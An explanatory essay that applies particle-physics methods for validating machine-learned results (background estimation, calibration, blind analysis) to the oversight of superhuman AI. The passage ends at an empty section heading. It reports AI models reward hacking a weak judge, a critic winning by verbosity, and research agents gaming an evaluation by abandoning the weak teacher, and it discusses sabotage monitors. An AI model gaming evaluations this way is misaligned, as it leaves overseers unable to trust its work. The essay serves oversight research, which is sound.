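# What particle physics practice for validating machine-learning discoveries offers the oversight of superhuman AI

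## The problem of results that nobody can check directly

Particle physics studies the smallest known constituents of matter and the forces between them. Much of the experimental work happens at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where beams of protons collide inside large detectors. In 2012 two collaborations there, ATLAS and CMS, discovered the Higgs boson, a particle whose field gives other fundamental particles mass. Each collaboration has more than 3,000 physicists.

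No physicist can point to one collision and say for certain that it contained a Higgs boson. The particle decays before it travels any measurable distance, so physicists infer its presence from what it decays into, as Junk and Lyons explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2021). Other processes leave the same products behind. For instance, a Higgs boson can end up as four electrons or muons, but so can a pair of Z bosons, which have been known since 1983. ATLAS and CMS could show that there were more such collisions near one particular mass than the known processes would produce.

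Machine learning does much of the sorting of collisions, and nobody can tell from a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) why it kept one collision and dropped another. The SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) says that such models can be hard to interpret and that this should change. Physicists still accept discoveries made with them because other procedures test the whole chain from detector to final number.

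A person who oversees an advanced AI system can be in much the same position. The system may deliver a long piece of code or a research result, and someone has to decide whether to rely on it or reward it even though no available expert can verify it directly. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge or train AI systems on work they could not reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the usual citation, and it defines the term as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

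### How people try to oversee work they cannot check

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model judges between them. Each side is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which is known as consultancy, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This comparison matters because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*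 (2026) points out, consultancy has the same structure as everyday use, in which one model answers and one person decides whether to believe it. But random guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is still far from reliable oversight.

Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most of Carro and colleagues' settings, and some did worse after the debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On coding and logic problems, adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less after a critic was added. They note that five pairings is a small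 sample.

Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the only judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for a model rewarded on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also held up much better with the critic as training went on. The researchers had to limit the critic's word count, because in early runs without a limit it won almost every round by writing at length, which is also a way of hacking the judge.

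Another approach splits a task into parts small enough for a person to check, then combines the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites the recursive summarising of books as an early success, but describes the evidence for scalable oversight methods in general as limited. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), parts can lose the context that gave them their meaning, and it is still unclear which tasks can be split usefully. For open-ended research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the parts will still require judgement and that no existing protocol can recombine verdicts that are uncertain and correlated. Physicists face a narrower version of the problem of recombining verdicts when they combine measurements that share a source of error, and much of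 the discussion between collaborations is about this problem.

Weak-to-strong supervision is an experimental stand-in for the future problem of overseeing superhuman AI. A weak model plays the human overseer and labels the training data for a stronger model. Researchers score the result from 0 (the strong model is no better than its teacher) to 1 (it does as well as it would have with true labels). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. However, one of the agents' better methods gave no significant improvement on a production model, and some agents gamed the set-up. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and stopped using the weak teacher. The researchers caught this and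 disqualified the entry, but they worry about an "alien science" of machine-made results that people can no longer check.

The remaining approach, often called sandwiching, tests an oversight method by having non-experts work with a model on tasks where specialists know the answer, then checking their results against the specialists' answers. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant alone and their own unaided scores on two question-answering tests. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software planning. A user without the skill to specify or verify a product steers a model that writes the product's requirements, and an expert evaluation measures how closely the document matches what the user wanted.

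As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In nearly all of the experiments, the researchers already had the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for that reason, and they point out that anyone who had such answers in practice would train on them directly and skip the judge. The evidence for these methods is therefore strongest on tasks where they are least needed. In the experiments that varied the gap between overseer and system, success fell as the gap grew.

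### From a collision to a claimed discovery

Physicists call the record of one collision an event. Around a billion collisions happen every second at the centre of ATLAS or CMS, and the experiment can record roughly a thousand of them. A real-time system called the trigger selects which ones to keep, and the rest are lost for good. Reconstruction software then combines the electronic "hits" in each event into particle tracks and energy measurements.

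The signal is the kind of event physicists are searching for, and the background is everything already known that can look like it. Physicists rely on simulation to predict both. As Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, they cannot write down a formula for the probability of a given detector reading, but they can run programs that generate artificial events of a chosen kind. Unlike real events, these come with labels, because the physicist chose what to generate.

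A search starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the data contain only background. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Cowan (2026), in *Statistics for Particle Physicists*, warns students not to confuse this with the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Junk and Lyons illustrate the difference by noting that perhaps half of all murderers eat toast for breakfast, but the probability that someone who eats toast for breakfast is a murderer is much smaller.

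Particle physicists usually restate p-values in sigmas because the p-values get very small. One sigma is one standard deviation on the normal curve, and more sigmas mean a smaller p-value. By convention, a discovery claim needs five sigmas, which corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million.

Suppose a search expects 100 background events and physicists count 130. Random counts of this kind scatter around their average by roughly its square root, here 10. The excess is 30 events, so the significance is

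(130 − 100) / √100 = 3.0 sigma,

or a p-value of about 1 in 740. The Particle Data Group (2026), which publishes the field's standard reference work, also gives a better approximation for counts. With n events seen and b expected, it is

√(2 × (n ln(n/b) + b − n)),

which comes to about 2.9 sigma, or 1 in 480. The two formulas agree well enough here.

Both assume that physicists know the background exactly, which they never do. The simulation may be slightly off, or the detector may measure energies a little too high. Uncertainty from imperfect knowledge of the detector, the simulation or the theory is called systematic uncertainty. Suppose the expected background is 100 events, give or take 10. A common rough treatment adds this uncertainty to the random scatter in quadrature, giving √(100 + 100), or about 14. The same 30 extra events then amount to 2.1 sigma, and the chance that background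 alone would produce an excess at least this large rises from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 60.

Collecting more data may not help much. With a hundred times as many events, the excess would be 3,000 events over a background of 10,000. That would be 30 sigma if random scatter were the only uncertainty, but a 10% uncertainty on the background is now 1,000 events, which limits the significance to about 3 sigma. In practice, systematic uncertainties tend to shrink as data accumulate, because physicists can use some of the data to measure the background more precisely, but they often shrink more slowly than the random scatter. The dangerous systematic error is one that nobody thought of. It is missing from the significance calculation, and Junk and Lyons note that it can produce a false discovery of any significance.

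Finding such errors is largely a job for other physicists. Junk and Lyons describe the procedure at CDF, a collaboration that ran a detector at Fermilab in the United States. The people who did an analysis first presented it in full to a working group on the topic and drafted a public note explaining it. Group members asked questions, some of which needed substantial new studies. The analysts had to satisfy the group on every point before they could show the result outside the collaboration, and they had to label it "Preliminary". For the journal paper, a committee of colleagues who knew the subject but had not worked on the result reviewed the draft. The whole collaboration could then comment, usually in two rounds, and the process continued until there was consensus, which could take months or years. Members who still disagreed could take their names off the paper.

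Large collaborations often have a statistics committee too, and its hardest cases usually concern systematic uncertainties. They also assign detector calibration to dedicated groups that serve every analysis, so that people hoping for a particular result have less chance to bias the calibration towards it, even unconsciously. The paper then goes to journal referees, who are often members of rival collaborations. Junk and Lyons think this outside check is valuable because a collaboration can convince itself of something false by repeating the same arguments.

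Nobody in this chain certifies that a particular event was signal, and nobody has to explain a network's weights. The reviewers go after the event selection, the background estimate and the list of uncertainties. Those are things a person can question even when a machine did the sorting, which is just as well, since machine learning now comes in at nearly every stage:

- the trigger, where fast models help to decide which collisions to keep
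- reconstruction, where networks help to turn raw detector signals into particles
- event selection, where classifiers separate likely signal from likely background
- anomaly detection, a search for events unlike the rest, without a specified signal
- since 2026, whole analyses, which AI agents have begun to run themselves.

Physicists who use the agents face the same problem as people who oversee AI, because they must check an entire analysis done by AI instead of a classifier within an analysis done by humans.

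### What each practice takes for granted

How much these procedures could help with AI depends on what they assume. For each one, it is useful to ask whether it needs cases with a known answer, independent errors, or a subject that does not react to being tested.

Particle physics has plenty of known answers to test a search against. A search for a new particle that decays to four electrons or muons ought to find the Z boson as well, at the right mass and in the right numbers. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the search. Junk and Lyons call such signals standard candles. Discoveries add to the supply, because a newly found particle can be used to calibrate later searches. AI overseers have a much patchier supply. Mathematics and code often come with answers or tests, but research plans mostly don't, and it is unclear how much a good record on the first kind of task predicts performance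 on the second.

A second opinion adds more confidence when it is independent of the first. Two experiments with different detectors and different people can still rely on the same theoretical prediction, so both can be wrong for the same reason. Such shared sources of error may be normal among AI systems. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver and the critic were the same model with different instructions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' full account of the weak-to-strong experiment, reports that parallel agents quickly settled on the same few ideas unless each one got a different starting direction.

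Junk and Lyons observe that particle physics has no double-blind analysis, because only the researchers need blinding. Muons do not adapt to being tested, so a measurement of how the detector responds to them stays valid for as long as the detector and its running conditions stay the same. An AI system in training, however, can adapt to the test. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic moved towards whatever the judge would accept. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and considered whether a cap would stop the gaming. They found that under any practical limit the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back.

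## Calibrating a classifier that nobody can interpret

Physicists calibrate a neural network much as they calibrate a detector, by feeding it cases with a known answer and recording the output. A classifier gives each event a score, which is higher for events that look more like signal. Physicists don't need to know why an event scored 17.5, as long as they know how often background alone scores 17.5 or more.

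A badly trained network gives high scores to the wrong events, so the search loses sensitivity and misses signals that it could have found. If the network is badly calibrated, its error rate differs from the stated one, so the search's p-values are invalid and physicists may announce a particle that does not exist. Duarte and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss imperfect simulation. Mistakes in the training data may produce a worse classifier, but the real systematic uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the data physicists use to measure its performance and the data they apply it to.

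### Why a poor network can have the right error rate

Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, use a statistical method called conformal prediction, which turns any score into a p-value. Physicists first fix the scoring function. They then score n background-only events that played no part in training, and compare the new event's score, s, with those scores:

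p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 1,000 background-only events score at least as high as the new event, then p = 3/1001, or about 0.3%. The 1 added to both counts is the new event itself, so p can never be zero.

For any fixed scoring function and any threshold α between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ α | null) ≤ α.

A physicist who flags every event with a p-value of 5% or less will therefore flag at most 5% of background events on average. To see why, suppose the new event is also background, which makes 1,001 background events in all. Nothing distinguishes the new one from the others, so its score is equally likely to have any rank, and the probability that it is in the top three is 3/1001. In general, p is the new event's rank, counted from the top, divided by n + 1. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1), and the number of ranks that give p ≤ α is (n + 1)α, rounded down, so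 the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. Tied scores can only make p larger, so the bound still holds.

This argument doesn't depend on what the network computes. It holds even for a random number generator, which would flag 5% of the background and 5% of the signal. A good network might flag half of the signal while still flagging only 5% of the background. Both have the right error rate, but only the good network is useful for finding the signal.

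The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case leaves the probabilities unchanged. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. The condition fails if the calibration events come from a different kind of background, or if the network was trained on them, because it may then score them differently from new events.

Even with exchangeable cases, the guarantee has limits. With n calibration events, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a single event needs about 3 million calibration events to reach five sigma. The guarantee is also an average over all background events, and it can fail badly for some of them. Araz and Spannowsky simulated background in six groups with different typical scores and calibrated them together. Valid p-values should average about 0.5, but theirs averaged 0.66 in the lowest-scoring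 group and 0.33 in the highest, although the combined set looked fine. Calibrating each group separately solved this, but it leaves fewer calibration events per group, and physicists have to choose the groups before they see the results.

### Where the background-only cases come from

Physicists usually look for a surplus of events, as they did with the Higgs boson, instead of judging each event individually, so they need a good estimate of how many background events to expect.

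*Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes a search for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which would then decay into a jet, a narrow spray of particles. Physicists can calculate the mass of whatever produced the two jets from the jets' energies and directions. Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of jets, and the number of pairs falls smoothly as the mass increases. A new particle would add a bump to this curve at its own mass.

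Physicists looking for a bump in one window of masses can estimate the background from the sidebands, the mass ranges on either side of the window. CMS also had a control region of jet pairs separated by wider angles than the new particle would usually produce. The physicists ran every method on this region first and found no significant excess, as expected if the methods do not create false excesses.

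Another common way to estimate the background uses two properties that are independent of each other in background events, with a cut on each that the signal tends to pass. If 1,000 events fail both cuts, 100 pass only the first and 50 pass only the second, then about 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 background events should pass both. This method needs no simulation, but it is unreliable if the two properties are related in background events.

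In the CMS search, the physicists made the estimate by fitting a smooth curve with three to five adjustable parameters to the data. They added the fourth and fifth parameters only where these significantly improved the fit. To check that their choice of formula did not create or hide a signal, they generated pseudo-experiments from a different formula and analysed them with the usual one. The resulting bias was mostly below half a sigma and never above one.

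Physicists still need simulation to predict what a signal would look like, and they correct it with measurements of known particles. When a jet recoils against a photon or a Z boson, for example, their momenta should balance, so any imbalance shows how far the jet's measured energy is off. CMS also corrected the simulated pattern of particles inside jets to match real jets. After this correction, the share of a signal that the anomaly selection would keep was still uncertain by 10–25%. This uncertainty affects the limits CMS could set on particular theories but not the significance of an excess.

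Some of the remaining uncertainties enter the final fit as extra unknowns, called nuisance parameters. In the earlier example, physicists expected 100 events, give or take 10, and saw 130. The fit can raise the background above 100, but with a penalty that grows the further it moves. If there is no signal, the best compromise is a background of √(100 × 130), or about 114 events. Comparing this fit with one that allows a signal gives 2.0 sigma, close to the 2.1 from the rough formula. In the CMS fit, the position of a signal peak could move by about 2% and its width by about 4% in this way, while the background parameters could take whatever values best fitted the data.

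### How a classifier can carve a false peak

A search for a bump works only if selecting anomalous events leaves the background curve smooth. Suppose the classifier gives higher scores to background events with masses around 3 TeV (about 3,200 times the mass of a proton) than to other background events. If physicists keep only high-scoring events, they will see a bump at 3 TeV even if there is no new particle.

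The danger is greatest for networks that learn to tell events inside a mass window from events outside it. If the inputs reveal the mass, even indirectly, as jet momentum does, the network can do this by picking background events with the right mass. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states*, tested one method on simulated background with and without a correction for momentum. The mass curve stayed smooth with the correction but was strongly distorted without it.

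Araz and Spannowsky show how large a false signal can get. They used public data from the LHC Olympics 2020, a competition in which more than a dozen teams searched simulated datasets for new particles. One dataset contained no signal, but CERN's *Machine learning ushers in a new paradigm for particle searches* reports that many groups found one in it. Araz and Spannowsky trained a simple classifier to separate a mass window from its sidebands and calibrated it on sideband events. The mass was not an input, but the input features were related to it, so the classifier flagged 8.7% of the background events in the window instead of 5%.

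The average background score differed only slightly between the sidebands (0.283) and the window (0.292), but with about 62,000 events in the window, the surplus came to 46 sigma. Only 0.6% of the events were signal, far too few to explain it. More calibration data did not help. The rate stayed at about 8.7% whether there were 100 calibration events or 380,000.

Araz and Spannowsky fixed the problem by giving more weight to sideband events whose scores were more common in the window than in the sidebands. This brought the error rate back to 5.0% and the excess down to 0.2 sigma. It also made the method less sensitive, roughly doubling the typical p-value of a true signal event. They could measure the 8.7% error rate because the data were simulated and they knew which events were background, which nobody knows in a real search.

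### What the anomalous-jet search found

CMS applied five methods to collisions recorded between 2016 and 2018. The size of this dataset was 138 inverse femtobarns, so a process with a cross-section (a measure of how likely it is) of one femtobarn would occur about 138 times in it.

The methods differ in how much they assume about the signal. VAE-QR uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each jet and then reconstructs it. It is trained on ordinary jets, so it tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. CWoLa Hunting, TNT and CATHODE train a classifier to tell events in a mass window from background, without labels for individual events. Any signal in the window should be the only real difference between the two. QUAK also uses simulated examples of possible signals as a rough guide. CMS ran two versions of CATHODE, one of which (CATHODE-b) also looks for signs of bottom quarks.

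| Method | Protection against a false peak | Events kept | Largest local excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-QR | Score threshold varies with mass, so the same share passes at every mass | Top 10% | 2.3 sigma at 4.9 TeV |
| CWoLa Hunting | Reweights jets by momentum | Top 1–5%, depending on mass | None above 1.5 sigma |
| TNT | Reweights jets by momentum | Top 1–5%, depending on mass | None above 1.5 sigma |
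| CATHODE | Compares real events with generated background of the same mass | Top 1% | 2.2 sigma at 2.3 TeV |
| CATHODE-b | Same as CATHODE | Top 1% | 2.9 sigma at 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | Removes the relation between score and mass | Varies with mass | 2.6 sigma at 4.7 TeV |

None of these excesses is evidence of a new particle. The largest, at 2.9 sigma, has a p-value of about 1 in 540 at the mass where it appeared, and correcting for the five methods and many masses tried would raise that p-value.

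The label-free classifiers show how far sensitivity and validity can come apart. With no signal in the window, the classifier has nothing to learn and picks events more or less at random. It would then keep only about 1–5% of a signal, which is no better than its rate for background. With plenty of signal in the data, it keeps 20–50%. The physicists do not need to know which of these classifiers they have in order to get a valid p-value, because they estimate the background from the mass curve of whatever events it selected. (They also made sure that no classifier scored the events it had trained on.)

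They do need to know it to say what the search could have found. CMS compared the anomaly methods with an inclusive search, which looks for a bump in all pairs of jets and ignores their internal structure. The biggest gain was for a hypothetical particle whose two jets each contain six smaller ones. The best anomaly method could reach five sigma with a signal 6.4 times weaker than the inclusive search would need. When only one of the two jets was unusual, however, the anomaly methods did worse than the inclusive search. For a 3 TeV particle of this kind, even the best gave expected limits two to three times weaker. An earlier CMS search designed for one of the test signals, a particle that decays to three W bosons, also set much tighter limits on that signal than any anomaly method did. Physicists who use these methods accept less sensitivity to the signals they have thought of in exchange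 for a chance of finding some they haven't.

### Recovering the top quark without labels

Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, argues in effect that an anomaly search also needs a standard candle, a known particle it should find. No known particle decays in the way the CMS Collaboration assumed for its search, so it adapted one of its methods to look for top quarks, the heaviest known particles, which often appear in pairs. CMS expected top quarks to account for about 1% of the events containing a jet with a mass near the top quark's.

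The physicists randomly labelled the two jets in each event first and second. They trained a classifier on the second jets only, to tell whether the first jet's mass lay inside a chosen window. In ordinary background the two jets are largely unrelated, so the classifier had little to learn from except the top quarks. This also protected against a false peak, because the physicists looked for the peak in the mass of the first jet, which the classifier never scored. They trained on half of the data and kept the 0.1% most anomalous jets from the other half.

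The physicists tried three windows. In two of them, 105–220 and 145–250 GeV, top quarks stood out at more than 10 sigma by a rough estimate. The best classifier's improvement in significance was only about 15% smaller than that of one trained on labelled simulation. In the third window, 65–150 GeV, which lines up poorly with the top quark's mass of about 175 GeV, the classifier did not learn to recognise top quarks, and the search missed them. This was an easier test than a real search, since the physicists knew what they were looking for and roughly where it was. Someone looking for an unknown particle would have to scan many more windows.

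The physicists then asked what they could have learned about the top quark if they had never heard of it. They took the most anomalous jets, replaced one property at a time with values from other jets, and measured how much the score changed. Three properties mattered most, and the anomalous jets differed from typical ones in each: their masses peaked at around 190 GeV (CMS had not calibrated this mass scale), they showed signs of bottom quarks, and they had a three-pronged structure. This is a fair description of a top quark, which decays to a bottom quark and a W boson that often decays to two more quarks.

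CMS warns against reading precise measurements off such plots. A classifier that has learned what the signal looks like also tends to select background events that resemble the signal, so the selected background is biased. But the plots are good enough for designing a dedicated search, and making them did not require interpreting the network's weights.

### Calibrating an AI system on solved cases

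An overseer can use the same procedure on an AI model without understanding how the model works. Suppose the overseer has collected 1,000 wrong answers that the model gave to problems with known solutions, along with the model's confidence in each. The model now gives an answer that nobody can check. The null hypothesis is that this answer is wrong. If only 2 of the 1,000 wrong answers came with at least as much confidence, then p = 3/1001. An overseer who accepts answers with p-values of 5% or less will accept at most 5% of the wrong ones, provided the solved and unsolved cases are exchangeable. This limit holds even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. For example, if the model reports 99% confidence in every answer, the overseer will accept almost none of them.

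Some mistakes in the answer key are harmless too. If a few of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and right answers tend to come with high confidence, the p-values will be too large and the overseer will be too cautious. When Araz and Spannowsky mixed 5% of signal into their calibration events in a simulation, the error rate fell to 0.9%, below the nominal 5%.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which kind of error calibration limits. Suppose a monitor scores another model's actions for signs of sabotage. Calibrating it on harmless actions, which are plentiful, limits false alarms but not how much sabotage the monitor misses. A false discovery is the worse mistake for a physicist, but for an overseer, missed sabotage is usually much worse than a false alarm. To limit missed sabotage, the overseer would have to calibrate on examples of sabotage, which are much harder to get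 unless someone plants them.

An overseer also cannot tell from a valid p-value what share of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the overseer accepts 5% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the overseer accepts 10 wrong answers and 400 right ones, so about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If 900 are wrong, the overseer accepts 45 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. Duarte and colleagues describe the same problem for classifiers trained on equal numbers of signal and background events when signal is rare in the real data. Physicists can correct the classifier's probabilities if they know the proportion of signal in both the training data and the real data, but an overseer does not know what share of the answers to unsolved problems are wrong.

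This calculation assumed that wrong answers to hard problems look like wrong answers to easy ones, which may not be true. On solved problems, the model's mistakes might mostly be low-confidence slips. On harder ones, they might come from a flawed method that the model applies with high confidence. A threshold that lets through 5% of the slips could then let through 30% of the errors caused by the flawed method. The shift could also go the other way and make the overseer too cautious. The overseer cannot tell from the solved cases which of these has happened, and collecting more of them would not help, just as 380,000 sideband events did no better than 100.

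Reweighting worked for Araz and Spannowsky because nearly everything in their window was background, so the scores there were a good guide to background scores. The answers to unsolved problems, however, are an unknown mixture of right and wrong. If an overseer reweighted the solved wrong answers to match the confidence of all the unsolved answers, the procedure would accept about 5% of the unsolved answers, however many were right. That is safe as long as right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but if most of the answers are right, the procedure rejects nearly all of them. The drawback of calibrating each kind of problem separately is that it requires solved problems of every kind.

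CMS avoided a version of this difficulty by leaving part of its data unsearched. Its label-free methods needed a sideband on each side of every search window, so the physicists used the lowest and highest mass ranges only as sidebands. An overseer of superhuman AI has problems with known answers only on the easier side, the situation CMS excluded. The overseer can still measure how quickly the calibration goes wrong as problems get harder, for example by calibrating on problems that students can check and testing on problems that only specialists can. If the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 5% to 9% over that step, the overseer has little reason to trust the 5% figure over the next one. A share that stays at 5% is encouraging, but assuming it will hold over the next step is still an extrapolation.

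An overseer may also have to judge a single research result or piece of code, whereas CMS could draw a conclusion from thousands of events without knowing which of them were signal. With 1,000 solved cases, the strongest possible evidence about one output is a p-value of 1/1001. If the overseer judges many outputs against the same set of solved cases, an unlucky set affects all the verdicts at once. Araz and Spannowsky found that this multiplies the variance of the number of false positives by about 1 + (new cases / solved cases). If an overseer judges 1,000 wrong answers using 1,000 solved cases, about 50 will get through on average, but that number will typically vary by about 10, instead of the 7 that independent verdicts would give.

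## Blind analysis: fixing the method before seeing the answer

A calibrated error rate applies only to the procedure it was calibrated for. If physicists change the procedure after seeing the result, the rate no longer applies, even if each change was reasonable. So in a blind analysis, they hide the result from themselves until they have settled the method.

The bias physicists want to avoid is mostly unconscious. Suppose an analysis contains several mistakes, some pushing the answer up and others down. If the first answer is well above the accepted value, the physicists look for mistakes until they have found enough to bring it down, then stop. The remaining mistakes go into the published result. If the first answer had matched the accepted value, they might not have looked at all. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias and think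 it is probably the most common kind of bias in the field.

Physicists can also bias a result through their choice of cuts, the requirements that an event has to pass. Klein and Roodman give an example in which 2,500 background events go through ten cuts that each keep 90% of them. About 872 should be left. If the physicists watch the signal region while they choose the cuts, and each cut ends up keeping 1% more events than it should, 963 are left. The extra 91 events look like a 3-sigma signal. (It would take some effort or luck to find ten cuts this biased.)

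### Signs of bias in past measurements

Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s came out about 17 km/s too low. A later study of their errors suggested that each investigator had looked for mistakes only until the result was close to the accepted value.

Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in newer data. They took about 80 measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each with the average published before it and with the much more precise average from 2004. They measured the disagreement with chi-squared, the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its squared uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties are right, chi-squared should be about 1 per measurement. It was about 1.6 around the earlier averages and 3.0 around the 2004 averages, so the measurements were closer to the values accepted at the time than to the modern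 ones.

This is weak evidence of bias, because Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves and, as they point out, a flaw shared by several experiments would produce the same pattern. Their case for blinding relies more on the argument that nobody can estimate afterwards how much the physicists' wish for a certain answer biased a result, whereas they can estimate the effect of a poorly known detector response and add it to the uncertainty.

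### Hiding the region where the signal would be

The modern practice began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The physicists were looking for a particle called the kaon to decay in a way that current theory forbids. They knew what mass and momentum the decay products should have, so they drew a box around those values and did not look at the events inside it. They chose their cuts using events outside the box, then looked inside and found no events.

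This method works only if physicists know where the signal would appear and can predict the background inside the hidden region from events outside it. Both conditions held in the search for the Higgs boson. By the end of 2011, hints of a new particle had appeared at a mass of about 125 GeV, so physicists hid that mass range in the new data and tested their background model on the rest, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*. At CMS, at least two independent teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis, and the collaboration approves the analysis before anyone looks at the signal region.

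PADME, an experiment at Frascati in Italy, did not meet the first condition. Its physicists fire positrons at a fixed target to look for X17, a hypothetical particle with about 33 times the mass of an electron. X17 would produce extra events at the beam energy that matches its mass. *Blind unblinding procedure for the PADME X17 data sample* (Bertelli, Bossi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the physicists knew this mass only roughly, so they could not tell which energies were safe to look at. This made even routine quality checks difficult, because a measurement that looked faulty might have been the signal. They devised checks that did not reveal a possible signal, and decided in advance how they would open the data and calculate limits.

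When the PADME physicists unblinded their data, they found a small excess at 16.90 MeV. *Hunting for a 17 MeV particle coupled to electrons* (2025) gives its significance as 2.5 sigma at that energy and 1.8 sigma after correcting for the other energies searched, or a p-value of about 1 in 28. The blinding makes it less likely that the physicists produced the excess by tuning their analysis, but an excess this small could easily be chance. *The COSMIC WISPers White Paper* (2026) reports that PADME took new data in 2025 at 36 beam energies around the excess.

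### Hiding the answer behind a secret number

If the result is a single number, physicists can look at all the data and hide only that number. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the exact angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He could not calculate his result until he learned the true angle.

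KTeV, a later experiment on kaons, did it in software. The program showed the physicists

displayed value = ± true value + C,

where it had picked both the sign and the constant C at random. The constant hid the answer, and the sign hid whether a given correction moved it up or down. The physicists had to reveal the sign early to finish evaluating their systematic uncertainties, but they revealed C only a week before they announced the result.

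The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab went further by building the blinding into its hardware. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength depends on every kind of particle, including undiscovered ones, so a precise measurement can reveal that something is missing from current theory. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found a value about 2.4 parts per million away from the prediction, so the Fermilab physicists knew which result would be exciting.

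In the experiment, muons circulate in a ring while the direction of their magnetism rotates. Detectors count the particles that the muons decay into, and the count rises and falls at the frequency of this rotation. To convert the frequency into real units, physicists need to know the exact speed of the detectors' clock. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that the clock had a secret offset in a range of 25 parts per million and that only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew its real frequency. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) gives a larger figure, up to 75 parts per million, and adds that the clock sat in a covered, locked crate that independent Fermilab scientists checked every week. Both figures are many times larger than the disagreement the physicists wanted to settle.

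Several groups analysed the same data, and each added another secret offset of its own in software so that it could not drift towards the other groups' answers. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how each group set its offset by choosing a phrase, which a program turned into a number that the group never saw. When the groups had finished, they all switched to one common offset so that they could compare their answers without learning the true value.

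*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports a final result averaged from seven analyses by five groups. When the physicists compared the analyses under the common offset, they found minor problems in two, and fixing these changed the answers by a few parts per billion. They then stopped making changes and asked for the clock frequency. Combined with the earlier data, the result was 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, and the *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) gives the same value. The physicists changed their analyses late in the process, but without knowing whether the changes moved the answer towards the theoretical prediction or away from it.

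Other experiments also separate the roles. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a Japanese system in which neither the person who wrote the blinding program nor the person who keeps the password may do the analysis. A Swiss experiment on the neutron gave its analysts only data with a false signal mixed in. According to *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* (2019), the collaboration later ran the finished analysis on the original data, and the two results differed by the size of the false signal, as they should.

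### Opening the data in stages

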